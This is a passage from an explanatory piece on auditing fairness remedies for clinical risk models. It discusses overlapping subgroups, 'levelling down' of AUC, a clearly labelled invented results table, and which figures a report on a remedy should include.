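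This can happen when groups overlap. In the test set of *Beyond Demographic Balance*, women make up 43% of White patients but at least 46% of Black patients. If the training data are similar, giving Black patients more weight also gives women slightly more. Age or insurance may differ more between ethnic groups than sex does, and a remedy that shifts weight towards younger groups could worsen the ranking of the oldest patients. An auditor should therefore recompute the AUC for every attribute after a remedy, including those it did not target.

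### When a gap shrinks because the best group got worse

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the model worse for the group it served best, without a matching benefit for anyone else. MinDiff did this in the income and rearrest datasets that Lahoti and colleagues used. It reduced the differences in false-positive rates between groups, as intended, but both the minimum and the overall AUC fell. In a poster on clinical prediction models, Pfohl (2020) also reported that penalizing differences between groups made the models perform worse.

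The following invented results show how the choice of summary figure can hide levelling down.

| | AUC in group A | AUC in group B | Gap | Minimum AUC | Macro-average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.915 |
| Remedy 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.885 |
| Remedy 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.890 |
| Remedy 3 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.940 |

Remedy 1 more than halves the gap but lowers the AUC of both groups. Remedy 2 removes the gap and slightly raises the minimum AUC, but it lowers group A's AUC by 0.06, which the minimum alone doesn't show. Remedy 3 hardly changes the gap, yet it is the best choice for both groups.

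Plotting the gap against the average AUC makes levelling down easier to see, because levelling down reduces both. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses such a plot for chest X-ray models. Pretraining on synthetic images reduced the gap between the best and worst groups from 0.051 (0.027 to 0.075) to 0.038 (0.021 to 0.055) on one dataset. The two intervals overlap widely, so an interval for the change itself would be more informative.

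A report on a remedy should include the following figures for both the original and the changed model, using the same test patients:

- the AUC and number of deaths in every group, with a paired confidence interval for each group's change;
- the overall, minimum and macro-average AUC, and which groups have the highest and lowest AUCs;
- calibration in each group, and sensitivity and the false-positive rate at the threshold the hospital would use;
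- the same results over several training runs of both models.

The developer should choose the remedy on validation patients and keep the test patients for the final comparison. Otherwise, if the developer tries several remedies, the one with the best result will often appear to work by chance, even when none of them does.
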